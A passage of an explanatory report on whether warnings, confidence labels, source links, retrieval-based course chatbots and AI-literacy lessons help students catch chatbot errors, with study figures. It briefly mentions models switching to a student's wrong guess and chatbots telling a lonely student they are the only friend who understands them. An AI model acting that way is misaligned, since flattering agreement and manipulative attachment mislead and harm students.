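| Share of answers with a warning that are wrong | 10% | 47% |
| Share of answers without a warning that are wrong | No such answers | 2% |

The constant warning appears on every answer, so it doesn't help the student identify which ones are wrong. If each check takes five minutes, a student who obeys every constant warning spends more than eight hours to find ten errors, while a student who follows the selective warning finds eight in 85 minutes.

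Most students won't check a hundred answers, so they may respond to a constant warning by trusting every answer a little less, which doesn't improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). They would then reject some right answers too, which would fit the mixed results for learning. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the signal more credible and keep learners engaged when they turn away from the chatbot.

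A chatbot that warns students only about doubtful answers needs a way to identify them. A model's own probabilities could help, because in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues they separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did. Warnings based on these probabilities would still miss errors that a model makes with high confidence.

Words convey such probabilities imprecisely. Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. According to *U-Lens* (2026), when a long reply contains several hedges, users still have to decide which doubtful parts matter for their task.

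### Confidence labels

Numbers and labels don't seem to work much better. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. In the wrong physics answer, the chatbot multiplied a force of 4 newtons by a mass of 2 kilograms to get an acceleration of 8, when it should have divided to get 2 metres per second squared.

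Many of the screenshots also had a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of these answers from 1 to 5.

| Answers compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |

The confidence label therefore had about as much influence as whether the answer was correct, and neither had much. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer would roughly cancel the slight suspicion the error raised. However, the participants were rating someone else's conversation, and students who had to hand in the answer might check it more carefully.

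Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it showed how much of the answer was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already done the checking, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

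### "Can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a general notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Like constant hedging, the notice appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't show learners which answers are wrong.

Nagashima and colleagues tested a notice of this kind with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising simultaneous equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints. Before each new method, some students read that Maddox can make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages.

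The warned students asked for about 1.1 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of mistakes or time taken. All of Maddox's hints were correct, because the researchers had written them in advance, so the experiment can't show whether warned students would catch a false one. It also isn't clear that the students were checking anything, since the extra hints came from the same fox they had been warned about.

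*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try a supposed health assistant. Its false claims included one that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them had to click it before they could continue. The rest had neither.

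The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, and nearly half of the participants did so when they had the option. Some of those who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with. Unlike the icon, the button also gave people evidence about the particular answer. A school chatbot could offer a similar button, provided that its checking tool was more reliable than the chatbot.

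### Links to sources

Students can use source links to check an answer, but the links also make the answer look more credible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in August 2024 with 308 American adults. Participants got eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with a chatbot's replies, half of which were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

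| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without an explanation or links, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, so links improved their judgement and didn't just change how much they trusted the answers. The improvement was small. If each disagreement with Theta is counted as a rejection, d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, rises from about −0.3 without an explanation or links to about 0.15 with links, which is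 still close to guessing.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate. The figure was 24% for those who ignored the links and 20% when there were none. Adding links to Theta's wrong answers also raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

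One way to help learners catch errors is to make a chatbot's answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The same probably holds for sources. A student is more likely to read two sentences quoted beside a claim than to search for them in a linked 300-page textbook. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence when it appeared in a panel within the page.

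### Contradictions in plain view

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap.

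A chatbot could also answer the same question several times and show where its answers differ. KQED, an American public broadcaster, describes a test in which researchers had an early version of ChatGPT answer mathematics questions repeatedly and compared the answers. Doing so cut the error rate from 25% to zero in basic algebra and from 29% to 13% in statistics. In one example, ChatGPT gave the right answer seven times out of ten.

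The chatbot could show only the most common of those ten answers, which would make errors rarer. If it also told the student that three attempts disagreed, the remaining errors would be easier to suspect. This warning helps less with the strongest models of late 2026, because nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on elementary questions recur when the question is repeated.

Leaving students to draw out a chatbot's contradictions themselves may not help much. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then return to the same questions and ask it follow-ups, such as why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people kept their original answer. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight. Some said their confidence had grown because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer.

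### An attempt before the answer

Students tend to check what surprises them, and a student who has already worked out an answer can be surprised by a different one. Some designs therefore withhold the AI's answer until the user has committed to their own, a method called *cognitive forcing*. According to *AI Watchdog*, it has reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations have in one-off decision tasks. But in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three versions of it failed, particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A student who wants to finish homework quickly may be similarly reluctant to think hard.

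It is unclear how well this carries over to studying. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), on AI help with mathematical proofs, suggests that researchers still need to test when a chatbot should ask students for an attempt before giving more help.

Attempting a problem before seeing the chatbot's answer doesn't help if the student and the chatbot make the same mistake. This happened to the Georgia Tech student who solved the circuit problem alone and got the same wrong answer as o1. The attempt could do harm if the software shows it to the model before the model answers, because models sometimes switch to a student's wrong guess. A safer design would have the model answer in the background without seeing the attempt, then show both answers side by side.

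### Answering from the teacher's materials

The most common way to reduce errors in a course chatbot is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant passages in approved materials and gives them to the model with the question. *Mobile-Accessible Seamless Agent (MASA)*, by Zhao, Mafaiti and colleagues, describes a typical system. A student might ask it, for example, when to divide by n − 1 in statistics.

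1. Before the course starts, the teacher uploads slides and readings. The software splits them into passages and turns each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers).
2. The software turns the student's question into an embedding and compares it with every passage. It usually does this with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A slide on sample variance might score 0.81, an exercise on spread 0.66 and a page of exam dates 0.12.
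3. It keeps the best few passages above a minimum score. If the minimum is 0.5, it keeps the slide and the exercise.
4. If no passage reaches the minimum, the chatbot replies that it doesn't know.
5. Otherwise, the model writes an answer based on the passages. In MASA, the teacher can also switch the model off, and students then get the passages themselves.

This should remove many errors caused by missing knowledge, such as an invented reading list or a definition that differs from the teacher's. The fourth step also lets the chatbot decline to answer.

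Other errors can occur at each step. The slide may contain a mistake, which the chatbot then repeats. The search may find the wrong slide, such as the one on population variance, which divides by n. The materials may not fully cover the question, and such gaps can lead to incomplete or misleading answers, according to *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025).

The model can also misuse the right passage. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus tutor called CourseChat, notes that retrieval controls the evidence given to the model but doesn't make the answer correct. It cites research showing that models often make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text, and that an answer with citations can still contain claims its sources don't support. Seeing a lecture slide cited beside such a claim gives a student more reason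 than usual to believe it.

### Measurements on course questions

In tests on course questions, too, models that invent less can still give wrong answers. In *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025), retrieval cut the average hallucination rate of several small models from 37% to zero, by the researchers' own marking. Yet one of the models, Phi-4, averaged only 18.4 correct responses out of 29 on course assignment questions. Stamatakis and colleagues also counted correct answers, and the two small models they tested did slightly worse with lecture slides, possibly because a model can stick to the slides and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

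Real students' questions are also messier than test questions. *EduGuard* (2026) tested a retrieval-based programming tutor on posts from a public forum for the CS50 course. The tutor was correct on 86.7% of them and had a hallucination rate of 6.8%, so some of its incorrect answers probably contained nothing invented. Many posts left out part of the code or mentioned course files that the tutor didn't have.

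Live courses have produced less evidence about accuracy. *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2025) describes a retrieval assistant that a graduate school in South Korea ran for 14 weeks in autumn 2024, in a programming course with 477 students. The school surveyed students before, during and after the trial, but surveys don't measure accuracy. Staff continued to answer critical questions and those about grades, which limited the damage an error could do.

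The best data from real use come from *EduWild* (2026), which analysed 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots set up by teachers. The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's planned steps and limits more often than they gave incorrect content. They also often overloaded learners, for example by asking several questions at once.

The researchers then built extra software to control the most common faults. In a test with 200 people acting as students, the software reduced the targeted faults per conversation by 65%, and reduced overload the most. Students with less to take in might have more attention left for spotting errors, but the test didn't measure that.

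### Do fewer errors make students careless?

Basing a chatbot's answers on retrieved documents may increase users' trust more than it improves accuracy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children trusted a chatbot more when it based its answers on documents they could identify. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Together, these results suggest that the errors a course chatbot still makes when using retrieval could be unusually persuasive. But the two studies involved different people, and neither followed users as a chatbot's errors became rarer.

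Some people may check a chatbot's answers whether or not they distrust it. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), users often described checking as a routine they followed even when they trusted the chatbot, and 68% said they always verify factual content. If they do check as routinely as they reported, they could keep doing so even after a long run of right answers.

Students who check a chatbot's answers less carefully can still accept fewer wrong ones if the chatbot becomes accurate enough. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a student catches 60% of the errors, so accepts 40 wrong answers. If a new design cuts the errors to 20, the student accepts at most 20, even without checking at all. But if it cuts them only to 70 and the student, reassured by the course logo, now catches just 30%, the student accepts 49. The riskiest design is therefore one that looks much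 more reliable than the old one but is only slightly more accurate.

One proposal is for the chatbot to make frequent errors on purpose. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode in which the student gives instructions in ordinary language and the chatbot writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to find. Because the mistakes are deliberate, a tool like this could point out any that the student missed. It would need to do so every time, or students could go on believing the errors they missed.

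## Does teaching students about AI make them better judges of its answers?

A well-designed course chatbot helps students only while they are using it, and most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general-purpose tools. Schools are therefore also teaching *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI systems and judge their output. Researchers have studied lessons ranging from a four-minute reading to a three-week summer programme, but few studies tested whether students could then tell right answers from wrong ones.

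### A short text for Estonian school-leavers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a very short lesson. In October 2024, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school read about ChatGPT online and then solved eight maths puzzles with its help. Nineteen randomly chosen students read a full text, which took them about four minutes. The other 17 read only its introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good for.

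The full text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, gave advice on writing prompts (the requests users type) and showed screenshots of its mistakes in logic and history. It also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and that its errors are hard to predict.

The puzzles came from a contest for students four or five years younger than the participants. For each puzzle, participants saw a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer and decided whether to use it. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In one puzzle, four girls were aged 3, 8, 12 and 14 in some order, and GPT-4o's working gave one girl's age as 6. Even so, 21 of the 36 students used its answer.

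| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that students used | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| Right answers that students rejected | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) |
| d′ | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Students who read the full text used slightly fewer wrong answers, but the difference could have been due to chance. They also rejected right answers almost twice as often, a statistically significant difference.

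The last row shows d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The control group rejected 44.1% of wrong answers and 19.1% of right ones, so its d′ is z(44.1%) − z(19.1%), or −0.15 + 0.87, about 0.7. The full-text group rejected 51.3% of wrong answers and 36.8% of right ones, so its d′ is z(51.3%) − z(36.8%), or 0.03 + 0.34, about 0.4. On average, the control group made the right decision on 5.0 of the eight puzzles and the full-text group on 4.6. The text seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at judging the answers.

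The gap between the two d′ values could easily be chance, since each group had fewer than 20 students, so it doesn't show that the text made the students worse judges. Puppart and Aru also left out five students who spent under 30 seconds on the full text. If anything, that should have made the lesson look better, because it removed careless readers from only one group.

Students had little chance to apply the text's advice during the test. The advice was to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and have it explain its reasoning, but the test used screenshots, so students couldn't question it. Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

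Taking more time may not make students better judges either. Students who spent longer deciding about the wrong answers used fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent longer on the right answers rejected more of them (0.35). The slower students may have been trying to solve the puzzles themselves.

After rejecting a wrong answer, students also had to solve the puzzle. They rejected 69 wrong answers and then picked the right one only 22 times.

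### A two-hour workshop in France

A longer, more practical lesson had better results, though on a different kind of test. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why a smooth answer can be wrong or incomplete. Each small group then got a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot, and rewrote it or asked a follow-up question if the reply fell short.

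Two days later, these pupils and a control group did six science exercises with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this. In an invented example, pupils might have to explain why an ice cube floats in water but sinks in pure alcohol, when the suggested prompt is only "Why does ice float?" The chatbot's reply could be entirely true but not explain why ice sinks in alcohol.

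| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Workshop pupils rejected more of the poor prompts, and when they accepted one, they were twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. They also seem to have been better at rewriting prompts. Pupils in the control group scored about four points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept one, but workshop pupils' scores showed no such drop.

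Clerc and colleagues also conclude that workshop pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Pupils in both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a good prompt, and the difference was larger in the workshop group. This evidence is indirect because the researchers used the quality of the prompt as a guide to the quality of the answer. It also covers only the exercises where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt.

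Pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, measured as d′, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on their doubts.

The comparison wasn't randomised. The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Also, 27 workshop pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were weaker or less keen than the rest, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. All pupils could use the chatbot during the test, so the workshop group's extra point doesn't show that they learned more science.

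The French study's results are compatible with those from Estonia because the two studies tested different skills. The French pupils had to notice that a reply didn't do what the task asked, which they could see by comparing it with the worksheet, while the Estonian students had to find a false step in an argument. The French study didn't measure whether pupils checked facts against outside sources or noticed sycophancy.

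### Showing students an obvious mistake

Some teachers start with an obvious AI mistake. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool for a world map. The tool labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and the teachers gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommends the demonstration for students who trust AI too much.

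Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, studied how such a lesson affects students' trust. They showed 26 middle-school girls five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The wrong ones were a long multiplication, a list of research papers and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. On average, the girls judged these three answers correct 59% of the time. Numbered steps and visible working persuaded many of the girls.

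The multiplication was 32,874 × 34,918. The paper gives ChatGPT's answer as 1147010, which is far too small, since 30,000 × 30,000 is 900 million. In one of the two workshop groups, 67% of the girls accepted this answer. In the other, a few girls began working it out themselves, others saw them and joined in, and only 36% accepted it. The groups were small and differed in other ways, but students may be more willing to check when they see classmates doing it.

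When the researchers revealed the errors, the girls' trust turned to disillusionment. One asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't even multiply. Her caution about medicine makes sense, but failing at long multiplication is weak evidence about whether a chatbot is right about photosynthesis. Solyst and colleagues didn't give the girls a new set of right and wrong answers to judge afterwards, so it's unclear whether the girls became better judges or just more suspicious, like the Estonian students.

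Younger children can do something similar with pictures. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two sessions in which 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved puzzles made of coloured squares. The children worked out a rule from examples, such as colouring the tallest bar blue and the shortest red, and then asked GPT-4o to solve the same puzzle. One girl expected it to succeed because "AI kind of knows everything". When it failed, her group burst out laughing. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw that its pictures were wrong.

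The children could see this because they had already solved the puzzles. Dangol and colleagues chose pictures because finding an error in text often takes knowledge of the subject. They describe eighth-graders who wrote down, without questioning it, an AI answer that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts.

Demonstrations like these can show students that AI makes mistakes, which many already know. They don't give students practice in finding subtler errors, such as a wrong date in a well-written paragraph. They also become outdated as models improve, because a prompt that used to produce a ridiculous map may produce a correct one in class.

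### Building a chatbot that makes mistakes

Students can also learn about errors by building their own chatbots. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* describes workshops with 115 learners from second grade to high school. The learners wrote instructions for their chatbots, set how confident the chatbots should sound, and tested them. When the instructions were vague, the software secretly replaced some replies with fluent but false ones so that learners would come across errors.

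Afterwards, the middle-school and high-school students rated their awareness of hallucinations higher than before, but they still tended to make their chatbots sound confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, middle-school students set their chatbots' confidence at 2.6 on average, and high-school students at 2.3.

Some middle-school students built chatbots that gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student still called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that when a teacher asks a class whether a chatbot is trustworthy, some students may be judging whether it works as designed, not whether its answers are accurate.

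The planted errors may also have wrongly taught students that clear instructions prevent errors, because they stopped once a chatbot's instructions were clear and specific enough. An ordinary chatbot can still be wrong even with clear instructions. One student added a rule telling the chatbot always to double-check its information and reported that this helped a lot, but the rule may have worked only because it made the software stop planting errors. The researchers didn't test whether students got better at detecting errors, so the workshops' effect on that skill is unknown.

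### Marking students on the errors they find

Some university courses give marks for finding errors, as the Georgia Tech exams did. Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* describes coursework in a second-year econometrics course at a British business school. The 211 students had to identify false statements in answers from ChatGPT-3.5. They could check the answers against their course materials, and the mark gave them a reason to do so.

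It is unclear how well the students did, because the paper reports in one place that 20% failed to detect the errors and in another that only 20% succeeded. The paper also describes a later survey of 43 students, some of whom first read that few of their classmates had found the errors. According to the text, reading this made them less confident in their own ability, but the paper's table shows they were more confident.

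Neither course compared its students with similar students who hadn't done this kind of assessment, so there is no evidence yet that the assessment helps students catch errors when nobody is marking their work.

An assessment in which every AI answer contains an error also rewards the wrong habit, because students do well by suspecting everything. Suppose instead that an exam contains ten AI solutions, four of them wrong, and gives one mark for each correct decision to accept or reject. A student who rejects them all gets 4 marks, and one who accepts them all gets 6. A student who catches three of the wrong solutions and mistakenly rejects one right one gets 8. Asking students to explain each error would further reduce the benefit of lucky guesses.

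### Checking a claim against other sources

Students who don't know enough to judge an answer themselves have to check other sources. Professional fact-checkers do this by *lateral reading*, which means opening new browser tabs to see what other sources report instead of studying an unfamiliar page. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) describes lessons in this method. An essay in Education Week (2024) recommends it as part of AI literacy and notes that expert fact-checkers don't rely on how something looks.

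The method needs some adapting for chatbots. Students can look up who runs a website, but as Solyst and colleagues note, this doesn't work for a chatbot's answer, which has no author. Students have to search for the claim itself instead.

The text that Puppart and Aru gave their students includes a good example of a claim that a student could check. ChatGPT had named Jaan Tõnisson, supposedly a wrestler, as Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist.

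1. Separate the claims. The answer contains at least two, that Tõnisson was a wrestler and that he won Estonia's first silver medal.
2. Look up the person in a new tab. An encyclopedia describes Tõnisson as a statesman, so something is wrong.
3. Search for the original question without the chatbot's answer in it, for example "first Estonian to win an Olympic silver medal". A search for "Jaan Tõnisson silver medal" would favour pages containing his name.
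4. Open one of the results and read the relevant passage. The summary at the top of a search page may also come from an AI. The passage should name Martin Klein, who won a silver medal in 1912.
5. Confirm this in a second source, such as the official Olympic results. These list Klein under Russia, because Estonia was then part of the Russian Empire.

The last step matters here because the sources agree on who won what but count different medals. A table of medals won by Estonia's own team starts after 1912 and gives a different name. A student who looked only at that table might reject Klein, who is the right answer if the question means the first Estonian.

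This check takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of sport. It works best for names, dates, quotations and references, which students can search for. A wrong step in a calculation needs a different check, such as redoing the step or putting the result back into the equation.

Lessons in lateral reading can work, at least for websites. In a field study published in 2022, Sam Wineburg of Stanford University and his colleagues had high-school teachers in an American school district give six lessons on the method. Students who took the lessons improved more than those in comparison classes at judging whether online material was credible.

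The same skill should help with chatbot answers, but students would also have to decide when to use it. They may be less careful with a chatbot they use every day than with an unfamiliar website, and a long reply may contain twenty claims. A study testing whether these lessons help students catch chatbot errors would have to record which claims students chose to check, as well as what they found.

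### What schools are teaching

The new course in Charleston, whose school district has about 50,000 students, covers checking AI answers. According to Gecker and Bynum, it uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to teach middle-school and high-school students that the reply may include made-up studies. It also teaches them always to verify facts, especially for classwork, and not to share personal information.

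The district wrote its own AI policy because South Carolina isn't among the 37 states that have published guidance. Its focus groups had found that students were using AI everywhere with little guidance.

In the past year, the AI specialist at Utah's education board led a statewide programme that trained more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of those in the state's public schools. The training begins with how AI works and covers bias, hallucinations, ethics and privacy. A $500,000 grant also paid for a team from one district to give more than 150 sessions around the state. Poorer districts elsewhere may not be able to afford this much training.

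Figures like these measure only how many teachers took part, and neither programme has reported testing whether students now accept fewer wrong answers.

Schools also differ a good deal in what they teach as AI literacy. The Star's *AI literacy is trending in schools. Here's why* (2026) reports that some schools have students examine the information chatbots produce, while others encourage them to make their own apps with AI. The New York Times' *A.I. Literacy Is the New Drivers Ed at This Newark School* (2026) describes a school in Newark, New Jersey, where teachers want students to steer AI instead of being steered by it. A student could become good at writing prompts or making apps without getting better at noticing false statements.

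Technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offer schools training in their own tools. They benefit when students use those tools, which is a reason to check how much of the training covers errors, though it doesn't make the training bad. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it".

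Teachers also have to keep their lessons current. In *Schools Play Game of Media Literacy Catch-Up as AI Use Rises* (Vilcarino, 2026), a media literacy consultant says it is hard for the field to keep pace with AI. Lessons on how to check a claim should stay useful longer than lessons on spotting particular flaws. A lesson from 2024, for example, might tell students to look for bad arithmetic or garbled text, which the strongest models now produce less often.

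In May 2025, the OECD and the European Commission published a draft framework for primary and secondary schools that divides AI literacy into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. In the first area, students should learn to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output, and to explain how AI can amplify biases in society. The framework gives schools common aims, but it doesn't show which lessons achieve them.

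### Do the lessons cover bias and dangerous advice?

Many of the lessons mention bias. The Utah training covers it, and a Charleston teacher plans to discuss examples of it in class. The text in the Estonian experiment warned that ChatGPT can repeat stereotypes about gender, race and age. But the test that followed contained only maths puzzles, so it couldn't show whether students had become better at noticing stereotypes.

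In a workshop run by Solyst and colleagues, girls compared two gift lists that ChatGPT had written, one for girls and one for boys, and guessed which was which. Seven of the 26 brought up stereotypes. Some liked gifts from both lists, including sports gear that ChatGPT had suggested only for boys. Others thought users could avoid the problem by not mentioning gender. That would help with a gift list, but not with a chatbot that already has the student's name or school records.

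This exercise is close to a paired audit, and a class could run a proper one. Half the students could send Leila's question about chemistry careers, and the other half could send the same question with "boy" in place of "girl". With thirty replies to compare, students could look for a consistent difference between the two versions and see how much replies vary even when the wording is identical.

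Education Week mentions research at Purdue University in which people who learned that AI struggled to recognise the faces of Black and brown people became more sceptical of its other responses. That scepticism may be useful. But a system's trouble with faces isn't evidence that it is wrong about an unrelated topic such as osmosis, and the scepticism could also be the same general suspicion that led the Estonian students to reject right answers.

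Dangerous advice gets less attention. The Charleston course warns about privacy, and The New York Times reports that some schools teach about deepfakes, including AI-generated nude images. Those harms are serious, but they mostly come from how people use AI or how companies handle data. Students also need to know what to do when a chatbot recommends mixing vinegar with bleach, encourages a crash diet or claims to be the only friend who understands them.

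Fact-checking doesn't suit some of these cases. When an AI tells a lonely student that it will always be there, the student has no claim to look up. It would probably help more to teach students which topics to take to a person, and who that person could be if the problem is at home. Neither the Estonian and French studies nor the workshops with younger children tested anything like this. Researchers could test it by showing children invented conversations and asking what the child in each one should do next.

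### Students' ratings of their own knowledge

Schools often judge a lesson by asking students whether they learned something. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but their d′ was no higher. They didn't feel significantly better informed about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them.

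In the French study, pupils' scores on the science exercises had almost no correlation with their answers to a questionnaire about their knowledge and opinions of AI (0.01) or to one about how well they monitor their own thinking (0.04). Neither questionnaire predicted how pupils handled the prompts. Nobody had validated the AI questionnaire for this age group, and it mixed knowledge with trust and attitudes, so a better one might predict more. But in the Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues, AI literacy also didn't predict how many bad suggestions students followed.

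Some research on adults, however, suggests that knowing more about AI does help people judge its advice. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which people with more background knowledge of AI were less likely to rely on it too much or too little. In another study, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose treatments in line with an AI's recommendations than those who were extremely familiar with it. These studies involved other kinds of AI. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education or experience, so the results don't show that a lesson would have the same effect.

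Students' own ratings are therefore a weak way to compare lessons, and a test of what students do would be better. The OECD plans to include one, on media and AI literacy, in the 2029 round of PISA. Students will work in a simulated environment that includes web search, social media and AI tools. This could provide the first comparison across many countries of how 15-year-olds judge AI answers. The test would need to include plenty of correct answers to distinguish students who judge well from those who distrust AI answers in general.
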